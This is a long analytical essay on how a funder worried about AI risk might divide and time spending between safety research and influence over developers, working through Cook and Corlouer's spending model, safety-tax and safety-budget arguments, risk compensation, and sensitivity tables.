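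Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests that developers could afford a high safety tax by reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If these agents cost ten times as much to run as ordinary ones, using them for every task would raise a developer's running costs tenfold, but using them for 1% of tasks would raise costs by only 9%. Research on slow and costly safety methods would then need much less influence to be useful than it seems to. But developers would have to recognise dangerous tasks in advance and keep sending them to the expensive agents when a deadline is close, and a funder may still need influence to make sure they do.

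How long developers have to pay for safety also matters. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems with a lasting solution, such as using fire-resistant materials in buildings, from problems that grow with the technology, such as computer security. Many problems have features of both. If alignment is like fire-resistant materials, research could end the need for influence once a cheap solution exists. If it is like computer security, someone has to get developers to keep paying for safety as long as they build more capable systems. The post's guess is that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. If so, a funder would need the most influence at that time, even if research later made it unnecessary.

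Influence also serves purposes unrelated to the alignment tax. Paul Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that Christiano applied the tax only to alignment, and that policy work appeared in two places, helping developers pay the tax and helping society handle the impacts of AI. Research that lowers the tax can replace some of the influence needed to make developers pay it, but does very little to help a government respond to the effects of AI once it works.

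### A developer's safety budget

Buck Shlegeris makes a closely related division in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). He assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer, and calls this amount the developer's safety budget. Better safety techniques make the system safer for the same loss of usefulness. With a larger budget, the developer adopts more safety measures or, at the extreme, declines to train or deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce.

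In this model, research and influence multiply. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% slowdown, and each percentage point of slowdown spent on safety removes two points of risk, for a total of 20. Doubling the quality of the safety techniques raises the total to 40, and so does doubling the slowdown the developer will accept. If the developer accepts no slowdown, even excellent techniques remove no risk. Multiplication corresponds to a ρ of 0, and γ is 0.5 if technique quality and accepted slowdown grow in proportion to the stocks of research and influence, respectively. The best one-year split is then 60% for research, whatever the price of influence.

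Christiano's tax and Shlegeris's budget describe the same developer but lead to different values of ρ. The tax applies to a single design, which the developer either adopts or rejects, so lowering the tax has the same effect as making the developer more willing to accept it. The budget covers a long list of possible measures, which the developer works through until the budget runs out. Developers face both kinds of decision. Shlegeris's model fits better when a company is choosing among dozens of small measures, and Christiano's when it is deciding whether to replace its whole training method.

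Shlegeris gives two reasons why a developer's safety budget might be limited. One is that it is a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the funder's values and beliefs but has a competitor perhaps a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up. More influence over this developer is of no use to the funder because the developer already agrees, but influence over the competitor could still be very valuable. Better safety techniques would also help, as would anything that gave the developer more time. Shlegeris points out that even progress in the developer's own AI capabilities could raise its safety budget, since a more powerful developer can be more cautious, though he expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies.

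When political will is limited, the developer cares less about the risks than the funder does, but the funder or people who agree with her can put pressure on it. In the clearest case, employees threaten to quit, and the developer agrees to change its policies up to a certain total cost. The employees then choose the changes that reduce risk most for that cost. Better techniques make their bargaining power more valuable because they can get a larger reduction in risk for the same cost.

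If the developer shares the funder's values but expects less danger, evidence about the risks can also raise its safety budget, and the developer may even be grateful for it. A research grant can therefore build influence directly, although the equations for the two stocks don't allow for this. This is a reason to spend more on research even if research can't replace influence at all. Such cases aren't evidence of a high ρ, because the research helps by producing influence.

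### When other people apply the pressure

Shlegeris argues that this division into techniques and budgets fails when a developer responds to people whose beliefs differ from the funder's, such as regulators, badly informed staff or the public. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies those people most cheaply. He thinks such cases are plausibly more important than cases of simple bargaining.

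In a hypothetical case, a developer can delay its next launch by a week and use the time either to install better monitoring of its models, which would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by two percentage points, or to write a safety report, which would reduce it by a tenth of a point. Legislators favor the report and don't know about the monitoring. If they press harder, the developer writes a longer report. If researchers make the monitoring twice as effective, the developer still won't install it unless someone persuades legislators, or others with power over the developer, to ask for it.

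A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover might solve this problem, because the developer would have to look for the cheapest real reductions in risk. Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible. He expects companies to impose risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than cap them. If a regulator approved a developer under a risk limit, Shlegeris would almost certainly think the risk assessment was wrong.

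In response, he recommends that advocates try to make a company more motivated to reduce risk and then steer that motivation towards measures that work. He also recommends campaigning for specific actions, chosen partly by how easy each one is to explain, verify and find supporters for. The cost to the developer is only one part of political feasibility, and may be a minor part.

A funder who relies on regulators or public pressure should probably choose different research from one who relies on friendly staff inside a developer, even if both spend the same share of their budgets on research. Shlegeris has favoured AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to, partly because outsiders can check control measures more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned. A technique that is slightly less effective but much easier to verify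 could do more good if the company using it isn't sincerely trying to make it work.

A single ρ is hard to find for a developer under this kind of pressure. While legislators know nothing about the monitoring, more research on it adds nothing, as in the bottleneck case. Additional general influence also adds little, since it produces longer reports. The developer lacks informed influence, so a grant for explaining research to legislators might achieve more than a research grant or a lobbying grant of the same size.

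### When safer technology encourages risk

Research may even do harm without influence. In Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer responds to safer technology by building something more powerful, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. In his simplest example, other people do some safety work, the developer then chooses how far to push its AI's capabilities, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is:

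$$P = e^{-\text{capability}/\text{safety work}}$$

Suppose the developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without its AI at 1, and each unit of capability at another 1. It chooses the capability that maximizes its expected value, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the sum of 1 and its capability. With two units of safety work, it chooses one unit of capability, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. With four units of safety work, it chooses three units of capability, and the chance falls to 47%. The extra safety work increases the risk because the developer adds more than enough capability to offset it.

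If a law had capped capability at one unit, the same doubling of safety work would have raised the chance from 61% to 78%. In this example, research is harmful without influence and very useful with it. The preparedness formula can't produce this result at any value of ρ, because under it more research never reduces preparedness.

Trammell doesn't claim that the effect is large for AI, and it shrinks or reverses under other assumptions in his model. If the people at the developer think life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, more safety work raises the chance of survival. The effect also disappears once a developer has pushed capability as far as it would want to even if there were no danger. In reply to a comment, he agreed that AI developers aren't currently holding back much for safety reasons, which means safety research can't make them much less cautious. He thinks there is a good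 chance this will change as AI systems become both more useful and more dangerous.

Evidence from other technologies is mixed. Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies in other areas found little or no such effect. Trammell suspects that some of these studies missed the effect because people change their habits slowly. He recommends looking for work that doesn't simply make the technology safer, such as policies that limit capabilities, or model evaluations that show a decision-maker the risk is higher than she thought. Both depend on influence at least as much as on research.

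### Choosing a value

A ρ near 1 fits a developer who will adopt any technique that is cheap enough, which is probably the case for minor measures, such as a filter that adds 2% to running costs. A ρ of 0, which corresponds to multiplication, fits a developer who will make a limited sacrifice and lets well-informed people decide how to use it. Risk compensation and uninformed pressure suggest a ρ below 0, at least until the funder has enough influence to cap capabilities or direct the pressure.

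The decisions that matter most to a safety funder tend to require a large sacrifice from the developer, such as holding back a dangerous model when a rival is a month behind. Better research can help the developer learn that the model is dangerous, and may eventually lead to a way to make it safe, but it can't make waiting a small sacrifice. A ρ of 0 or a little below therefore seems easier to defend than 0.3. The best argument for a higher value is that research could still lead to an alignment method with almost no alignment tax. A funder who thinks this is likely should put more money into research as influence becomes more expensive.

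A ρ of 0 also has a practical advantage, because the answer no longer depends on the units. The share of a one-year budget that should go to research is then:

$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta_R}{\gamma\,\eta_R + (1-\gamma)\,\eta_I}$$

The funder still has to choose γ, which she can do by asking whether 1% more research or 1% more influence would help more. If she thinks they would help equally, γ is 0.5 and research should get 60% of the money, because its returns diminish more slowly. If she thinks the extra influence would help 1.5 times as much as the extra research, γ is 0.4 and she should split the money evenly.

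## How timing and the chance of success set the best split

The 60% share for research applies to a funder who spends her whole budget in one year and needs the results at the end of it. If she doesn't know when AGI will arrive, she also has to consider how much of what she buys will last until then, and how much being better prepared would help in each year it might arrive.

### The success curve

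Cook and Corlouer turn preparedness, S, into Q, the probability that AGI goes well, with a logistic function:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. Users enter l and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and these determine S₀. The table shows the three difficulty levels tested, with today's preparedness set to 20.

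| Difficulty | Chance of success today | l | Preparedness needed for 50% | Gain from one more unit today | Gain from one more unit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25 | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 42 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 84 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

Two slips could mislead anyone rebuilding the model. The list of best guesses pairs the medium case's 10% chance of success today with a steepness of 0.15, which would put the 50% point at about 35 units. The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website leaves out the inverse, giving Q = 1 + exp(−l(S−S₀)). On the medium curve, that formula would make today's probability of success 1,000%, and more preparedness would lower it.

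The difficulty of the problem affects the best split only indirectly, by changing which arrival dates count most. For any given arrival date, an extra unit of research and an extra unit of influence both raise preparedness, and the slope of the curve linking preparedness to the chance of success multiplies both gains by the same factor. But if the community can't reach the steep part of that curve until the 2040s, the funder should favour spending that will still be useful then, which is mostly research.

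Some 2026 models produce a similar curve in a different way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard that accumulates while capable models are in use and while developers train stronger ones. If the hazard adds up to H, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). Safety knowledge is again a stock, and it lowers the hazard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25% if nobody slows development, and a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. If researchers could finish that year's work before the danger began, the chance would rise to 61%. A second year would raise it to 84%, and a third to 94%.

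These gains shrink from the start, whereas on Cook and Corlouer's medium curve each unit helps more than the last until preparedness has doubled, so a funder who believes the hazard version has less reason to save money for a large amount of spending later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that doing more safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with working at a constant rate. But nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the hazard, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges, so the figures in all three papers rest on assumptions.

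### Why a poor funder saves and a rich one spends

Whatever the funder doesn't spend earns a return, r:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r(t)\,M - x_R - x_I$$

M is her money, and x_R and x_I are her yearly spending on research and influence. Cook and Corlouer start r at 20% a year and let it fall towards 8.5% over about a decade. They based the 20% on an estimate that effective altruism's wealth grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, that wealth would have grown about 6% a year.

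The funder chooses her spending to maximise:

$$U = \int_0^{\infty} Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here p(t) is her probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and d is the discount rate, set at 2% a year. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one in 2022.

Some funders think AGI may go well or badly whatever anyone does. Cook and Corlouer tell them to set those cases aside and enter the chance of success only for worlds where preparation matters. If there is a 50% chance that preparation matters, the differences between plans halve, but the best plan stays the same. This shortcut fails if that chance depends on when AGI arrives. A funder who thinks that AGI in 2028 would go badly regardless, but that preparation could matter in 2040, should give 2028 less weight.

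The S-shape can make saving worthwhile for a funder with little money. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive on an early date or a late one, and saving takes 10 units of preparedness from the early date and adds 15 to the late one. On the medium curve, a poor funder who would otherwise have 30 units on both dates has a 23% chance of success. Saving lowers that chance to 10% on the early date but raises it to 57% on the late one, so her average rises to 34%. For a rich funder who would otherwise have 60 units on both dates, the same trade lowers the average from 86% to 83%, because she is already past the steep part of the curve.

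Cook and Corlouer found this pattern when they varied the starting budget from their original $4 billion. The funder spent at a much higher rate with $40 billion than with $400 million. The exception is a funder so far down the curve that she could never afford to reach the steep part. She should spend more steadily, since saving wouldn't get her there.

Despite the S-shape, extra money added less as the budget grew in the same runs, because diminishing returns to yearly spending outweighed the upward bend in the curve. The objective was 0.09 with $400 million, 0.22 with $2 billion, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.39 with $6 billion. Each extra billion added about 8 percentage points at the bottom of that range and 3.5 at the top.

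### The equal-value rule

Cook and Corlouer use optimal control to search for the best plan. This branch of mathematics deals with choosing a series of decisions when each one affects later options. It gives each stock a shadow value at each date, which is the gain in the final objective from holding one more unit of that stock then. Once the funder knows the shadow values, she can use them to compare what a dollar would buy each year and set that year's spending. This avoids comparing every possible schedule, which would be infeasible.

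The calculation combines the present contribution to the objective with the growth of every stock, each weighted by its shadow value:

$$H = Q\,p\,e^{-dt} + v_M\frac{dM}{dt} + v_R\frac{dR}{dt} + v_I\frac{dI}{dt}$$

(This H, called the Hamiltonian, has nothing to do with the hazard.) Spending another million on research costs the funder v_M, the shadow value of a million in savings. It also adds η_R·x_R^(η_R−1)·R^α_R units of research, each worth v_R. As in the one-year split, the gains from research and influence must be equal on the best plan, and both must now also equal the cost:

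$$v_R\,\eta_R\,x_R^{\eta_R-1}R^{\alpha_R} = v_I\,\eta_I\,x_I^{\eta_I-1}I^{\alpha_I}\,c = v_M$$

At the best split, the last dollar has the same value whether it goes to research, influence or savings. For example, a funder might have $100 million to spend this year, 12 units of influence, a competition factor of 0.6 and Cook and Corlouer's values for everything else. She should put 68% into research if a unit of research and a unit of influence have the same shadow value, but 46% if a unit of influence has twice the shadow value of a unit of research.

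Saving more for later shifts the split of current spending slightly toward influence, even if nothing else changes. If savings become twice as valuable, research spending falls by 63% and influence spending by 58%. Returns diminish faster for influence, so a smaller cut is enough to make another dollar spent on it worth as much as a dollar saved.

Savings are more valuable if the funder has a use for money after AGI. Cook and Corlouer assume she doesn't, and require her money to run out by the end of the period they model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* instead uses the logarithm to value whatever capital is left when AGI arrives.

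The shadow values have to change over time in a particular way, and here the published equations contain another slip. They give the rate of change of v_M as dH/dM, and likewise for the other two stocks, but each needs a minus sign. With no fire alarm, the correct version for money is:

$$\frac{dv_M}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial M} = -r\,v_M$$

If money earns 20% a year, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because it will have grown by then. Without the minus sign, next year's dollar would be worth more, even though the funder could get it by saving less than a dollar today. The mistake may be only in the write-up, not the notebook, but anyone who copies the equations will get the wrong answer.

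### How far away AGI is

A unit of research or influence helps only if some of it is left when AGI arrives. At Cook and Corlouer's depreciation rates, 86% of a unit of research bought now is left after five years, compared with 29% of a unit of influence. After twenty years, 55% of the research is left and less than 1% of the influence. The best split therefore shifts from influence towards research as the expected arrival of AGI gets later.

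The feedback from existing influence, α_I, weakens this effect. While influence lasts, it makes further influence cheaper, so an early unit lets the funder buy extra influence at a lower price, some of which remains later. If she spends just enough to keep her influence steady, the benefit of an extra unit shrinks at 0.25 × (1 − α_I) a year. With α_I at 0.3, that rate is 0.175 rather than 0.25, and 42% of the benefit remains after five years. But the range for α_I is wide, so this correction could be much larger or have the opposite sign. At −0.75, only 11% would remain after five years, and at 1 the benefit would never fade.

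The next table applies the equal-value rule to the same funder's $100 million for this year. It assumes that AGI arrives on a known date and that a unit of each stock would be equally useful on that date.

| Years until AGI | Research left | Influence left, without feedback | Influence left, with feedback | Research's share of this year's budget, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 84% | 72% |
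| 5 | 86% | 29% | 42% | 84% |
| 10 | 74% | 8% | 17% | 93% |
| 20 | 55% | 0.7% | 3% | 99% |

The exact shares depend on the arbitrary units, but the direction in which they shift does not. The shares also apply only to this year's money. A funder who expects AGI in twenty years will still want influence when it comes, but she can buy most of it later.

How much later depends on how quickly the price rises. With a known arrival date, the equal-value rule implies that spending on either stock should grow each year at the rate:

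$$\frac{r + |\lambda|(1-\alpha) + g_c}{1-\eta}$$

Here g_c, the growth rate of the competition factor, is zero for research and negative for influence. With a return of 8.5%, research spending should grow at about 16% a year. Influence spending should grow at about 32% a year if its price stays the same. But the competition factor falls by about 14% a year between 2026 and 2040 on the curve that fits Cook and Corlouer's numbers. In their published equation, this decline lowers the growth of influence spending to about 15%, close to the rate for research, so the split hardly changes. In the price form, where competition only reduces how much influence each dollar buys, influence spending should still grow at about 29%. A funder who finds the price form more believable should therefore start with research and shift towards influence as AGI gets closer.

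### When the date is uncertain

A funder who plans around her median timeline can misjudge how much of her influence will last. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20. With the feedback included, she can expect 37% of today's influence to last until AGI. If she planned for the midpoint, 11 years, she would expect only 15%. For research, the two figures are close, at 75% and 72%. The value of influence bought now depends mostly on the chance that AGI arrives within the next few years.

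Cook and Corlouer use a distribution that keeps the chance of AGI within a few years low. Users give two dates with a probability for each, and the notebook fits a log-normal curve, which starts at zero and rises gradually. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. A curve fitted to the first two dates gives about a 7% chance of AGI within three years, and one fitted to the last two gives about 12%. A funder mainly worried about the next three years should estimate that chance directly instead of taking it from the fitted curve.

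She doesn't need to be precise about the rest, however. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one could improve her result by 40% by changing her plan. Moving the other way gained 20%. The post's discussion instead describes larger gains for people who start out confident in short timelines, so only the rough size of the gains seems reliable. Going from 40% to 60% confidence in either forecast made little difference.

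The value of success may also depend on when AI research is fully automated. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, because fast progress in 2027 could concentrate power in very few hands. It also estimates that such a future would be 55–90% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045.

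A funder who agrees can multiply p(t) by these values. For research, the bonus for 2035 is large enough to offset eight years of depreciation. It is far too small for influence, which falls to about a quarter of its starting value in that time, even with the feedback.

The model also assumes that money becomes research or influence immediately, but real projects take time, and some kinds of influence take longer than some kinds of research. Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable if AGI is near, because those companies are then likely to build it. Supporting candidates for junior political offices is useful only if they have time to reach senior ones. In research, detailed plans that use existing techniques suit short AGI timelines, while building a safety field in China suits long ones.

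*neartermists should consider agi timelines in their spending* describes a simple case in which AGI is known to be a year away and slow projects have no benefits after it arrives. All the money should then go to fast projects. A place inside a leading developer and a ten-year campaign for a law are both forms of influence, but near AGI favours the first and probably not the second. A funder should compare how soon each grant will start to work as well as how long the results will last.

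### Money held back for a fire alarm

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder learns exactly how long she has until AGI when the fire alarm sounds. Cook and Corlouer suggest half a year, their guess at how far a less careful developer would lag behind a leader that was holding back AGI for safety reasons. The funder can spend only a tenth of her remaining money in that time, because she may doubt the alarm or be unable to sell assets and make grants quickly enough.

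They expected money spent late to achieve little, because panic and secrecy could waste effort and developers might become more suspicious of outsiders. They set the returns exponent for late research at 0.05 and lowered the one for influence from 0.2 to 0.1. But they expected existing stocks to help more, since frightened people may look for an organisation they already trust.

Suppose the alarm sounded today and the funder spent $400 million, split equally between research and influence. At a competition factor of 0.6, research would rise from 27 units to about 29 and influence from 12 to about 13. Preparedness would rise from 20 to 21.5, which on the medium curve would raise the chance of success from 10% to 11.5%.

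They found much bigger benefits over a whole plan. A six-month alarm raised the objective by 36%, and a one-year alarm with twice as much money available raised it by 56%. They were surprised that the alarm also made the funder spend faster beforehand. But when Cook added new simulations a month later, he wrote that leaving the alarm out would probably raise the recommended spending rate.

Philip Trammell found a more basic problem, which is that the value of late spending depends on the unit of money. The model lowers the exponent on spending after the alarm, but this reduces output only when the number being raised is above 1. Counted in millions, $200 million a year is 200. It produces 200^0.3, or 4.9, units of research a year before the alarm and 200^0.05, or 1.3, after it, so late spending is much less productive, as Cook and Corlouer intended. Counted in billions, the same sum is 0.2,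 which produces 0.62 units before the alarm and 0.92 after it, so late spending is more productive.

Cook replied that the main results included no spending after the alarm, and that the model measured money in millions and started with thousands of them, so the order wasn't reversed. This answers the objection for the main results, but the 36% and 56% figures are still in doubt because the size of the gap between early and late spending depends on the unit.

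Cook proposed using the same exponent for both periods and multiplying late output by a constant, k, so that late spending of x would yield k·x^η. Changing the unit of money would then affect both periods equally. With k at 0.27, late research at $200 million a year would be as unproductive as in the original version. But doubling late spending would add 23% to research output instead of 4%, so the model would no longer assume that extra money hardly helps at the end. A user who wants to keep that assumption could divide late spending by a fixed reference sum, such as $200 million, before applying the lower exponent. Cook later wrote that he had not computed results with a corrected approach.

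The choice of late returns matters more now that some philanthropists plan to save most of their money for the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money then in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by that point, and that AI workers would remove the hiring bottleneck that stops organisations from growing quickly.

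*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) recommends that a large donor give 30–50% of their budget before the end of 2029, instead of the 5% or so that it reports a draft by MacAskill suggests. One argument for giving sooner is that many future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as the large donor's. A billion dollars that makes up half of this year's philanthropy might grow to ten billion and be only 1% of a later year's. The other argument is that organisations need calendar time to earn trust and legitimacy. This seems a stronger reason to fund influence early than research, because an AI that does research is much easier to copy than a reputation.

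If saved money can buy AI research at the end, research bought now loses some of its value relative to influence. If late spending doubles the research stock, a unit of research bought now is worth 24% less relative to a unit of influence than it would be without the late spending when ρ is 0.3, and 38% less when ρ is 0. These figures account for existing research helping late research. A funder who expects this late spending should put more of her early money into influence.

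## What the model recommends and how firmly

Cook and Corlouer's published results use inputs from October 2022: $4 billion to spend, capital growing at 20% a year, and a median date for AGI at least eight years away. A funder in December 2026 therefore shouldn't copy the resulting budget. The runs are still useful for seeing how the best plan changes with the inputs and how much a funder loses by following a different plan.

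### The nine cases

Cook and Corlouer combined three AGI timelines with three levels of difficulty. The shortest timeline gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030. The middle one gives 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the longest gives 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. The difficulty levels are the three success curves described earlier, which range from a 25% chance of success today in the easy case to 4% in the hard one.

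The table shows roughly what share of her capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. It also shows how much better the best plan scores than a plan that spends 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year.

| Difficulty | Spending, 2030 median | Gain | Spending, 2040 median | Gain | Spending, 2050 median | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 37.6% | 18% | 18.4% | 15% | 11.8% |
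| Medium | 30% | 39.3% | 12% | 14.9% | 10% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 12.3% | 6–8% | 5.85% | 5–9% | 1.55% |

Two of the spending figures are ranges because Cook and Corlouer contradict themselves. For the hard case with a 2050 median, they give 6.5%, about 5% and 9% in different places.

The gains are relative to the constant plan's chance of success, so if that chance were 30%, a gain of 14.9% would raise it to about 34.5%. The gains are smallest where the best plan spends least, because a funder who should spend 5–9% a year loses little by spending 4%.

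Cook and Corlouer call these gains lower bounds because better plans than the ones they found may exist, and because they counted the constant plan's successes at any date but the best plan's only before 2100. In the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, however, they put the gain in the medium case with a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in that version's table. In the LessWrong version, they say only that the gain is generally at least 5%, which fits eight of the nine cases.

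They also compared the best plan with spending exactly what the capital earns, which keeps the capital constant. The best plan was usually only 5–15% better. With a return of 20%, spending only the earnings means spending 20% of the capital in the first year, or about $800 million, far more than the 12% a year they recommend in the middle case. Quite different spending rates can therefore give similar chances of success.

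### Why the split comes out near half

In all nine cases, research and influence each got roughly half of the money. Influence spending then fell faster than research spending, especially after 2030. Cook and Corlouer think competition is the likely cause, because it makes influence more expensive. If so, the fall is probably too steep, because their equation exaggerates the price rise.

The paper doesn't explain the even split, which is surprising because the one-year calculation gave research 76% of the money at the same values of the substitution parameter ρ and the competition factor c. But that calculation started with no research or influence, while the funder in the full model already has stocks of both. The explanation below is an inference from the paper's equations, using rough stocks of 27 units of research and 12 of influence.

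Feedback favours spending on influence, because the 12 units the funder already has make more influence cheaper. Suppose she spends $480 million a year, or 12% of $4 billion. If AGI were about to arrive, the best share for research would be about 68%, compared with 77% for a funder with the same budget who started from nothing.

Depreciation has two opposing effects. First, it makes influence scarcer and so more valuable. If the funder splits the $480 million evenly each year until 2030, research grows from 27 units to 58 and influence falls from 12 to 8.5. An extra unit of influence is then worth 2.6 units of research, up from 1.2 in 2022. Second, most of the influence she bought in 2022 is gone by 2030, which is a reason to buy less of it early.

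The next table combines these effects for a case in which AGI arrives in 2030, the split stays the same every year, and competition follows the curve fitted to Cook and Corlouer's numbers.

| Share to research | Research in 2030 | Influence in 2030 | Preparedness | Chance of success, medium curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 58 | 8.5 | 30.6 | 24% |
| 75% | 63 | 7.4 | 31.2 | 25.5% |
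| 90% | 65 | 6.3 | 30.8 | 24.6% |

The best share for research is about 75%, so existing stocks, feedback and depreciation don't fully explain the published split. But an even split lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Cook and Corlouer warn that their solver doesn't always find the best plan, and it could easily miss an improvement that small. The solver can move away from an even split, since it put nearly all the money into research when they made research and influence perfect substitutes. The notebook may also start with different stocks than those assumed here.

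The even split is weak evidence that a funder should divide her money equally. More usefully, the table suggests that at these inputs, giving research anywhere from 50% to 90% of the money produces nearly the same result. That wouldn't hold if research and influence were poor substitutes and influence had become very expensive.

### Changing one input at a time

The notebook has around 40 inputs, whose values are Cook's quick guesses. To see which ones matter, Cook and Corlouer changed one input or a related group and kept the rest fixed.

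They tried discount rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% a year. A higher rate made the funder spend faster now. A higher rate should also favour influence slightly, because a funder who cares mostly about the next few years loses less to depreciation. However, they report only the effect on total spending.

They also tried slower capital growth. In one run, capital grew at 10% a year, falling to 5% within about five years, and in another it grew at 5% throughout. The best plan in both was to spend less, but still more than the community was spending at the time, which they estimated at no more than 3% a year. The 5% run is now more relevant because it is close to the growth of effective altruism's wealth without Bankman-Fried's fortune.

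His bankruptcy also cut the starting budget. Removing his $17 billion from Cook and Corlouer's estimate, while keeping the same proportion for AI risk, reduces that budget from $4 billion to about $1.9 billion. Their runs with different budgets show how such a cut affects the score, which is the chance of success after discounting.

| Starting money | Score | Compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
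| $4 million | 0.031 | 0.10 times |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.14 times |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.29 times |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 0.69 times |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 1 times |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 1.22 times |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 2.11 times |

Ten times the money gives only 2.1 times the score, and halving the money lowers the score by 31%. In the middle case of the nine, following the constant plan instead of the best one lowers the score by 13%, so the loss of one donor probably did more harm than a poor schedule would have.

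The scores in this table shouldn't be combined with the nine cases. With a 2040 median and a 2% discount rate, even certain success would score only about 0.63, below the 0.668 shown for $40 billion. Cook and Corlouer must have used an earlier timeline for these runs or rescaled the score.

The score at the bottom of the range shows that the notebook treats depreciation as a loss and doesn't share the published equation's sign error, which makes influence grow by itself. With that error, a funder with almost no money would have over 1,000 units of influence by 2040 and success would be nearly certain, but her actual score is 0.031.

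Cook and Corlouer also varied the returns exponents, η_R for research and η_I for influence. They used 0.15 and 0.1, then their usual 0.3 and 0.2, then 0.45 and 0.3. Higher exponents made the funder spend faster, because large yearly budgets were less wasteful. But the exponent for research was 1.5 times the one for influence in every run, so the runs provide little evidence about the split. When ρ is 0, the one-year formula allocates 69% of spending to research in all three runs.

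Changing one exponent without the other can shift the split substantially. In the same formula, with the research weight γ still at 0.6, research gets 90% if η_R is at the top of Cook's range and η_I at the bottom, and 23% if these are reversed. Cook and Corlouer warn that the split could easily change with different returns. The split looked unimportant in the budget table only because the table held the exponents fixed.

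The model yielded few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should save her money for later. In one such case, the median date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success today is only 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research is a good substitute for influence (ρ = 0.8). The funder has almost no hope if AGI comes early, so she saves in case it comes late. Saving suits her partly because she can do without influence, which gets more expensive while she waits.

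Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. The units error he found in late spending doesn't affect the main results, but uncertainty about the other inputs does.

### Drawing the inputs at random

A plan that is best for one set of guesses may do badly if the guesses are wrong. Cook therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation in November 2022, drawing the inputs at random many times and looking for a plan that does well on average. He varied nearly every input, including the return on capital, so the funder could lose money in some runs.

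Among plans with a constant spending rate, the best spent 4–6% of capital a year. Among plans that change rate once, in 2030, the best spent about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. Cook also tried plans with four periods but advised readers not to take that result seriously, because he had used few samples and run the search only briefly.

These rates are much lower than most of those in the nine cases. A plan for a single case can put money where that case needs it, while a constant rate has to work whether AGI comes in five years or fifty. Allowing spending after a fire alarm probably lowered the best rate too.

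The 4% plan used as the slow alternative in the nine cases falls within the range that Cook found best here. The simulation still supports his claim that the community was spending too slowly, since it spent at most 3% a year. But the simulation gives much less support to spending 25% or 35% a year.

It also doesn't show how to divide the money, because Cook fixed the split at 50:50 in every run. A funder could reuse his method by fixing total spending, at 6% a year for example, and comparing research shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% across the same random draws. That would show whether any one split still does well when the returns exponents, depreciation rates and ρ are all uncertain. Until someone does this, the only support for the even split is the nine cases, which all use the same guesses for those inputs.

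### A model of capacity and crunching

Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model that doesn't separate research from influence. It has one stock of things that grow, K, which includes money, skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can use up this capacity at a rate x to produce C, work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. They call this crunching:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = r\,K - x \qquad\qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = c(t)\,x^{\eta} + \lambda_C\,C$$

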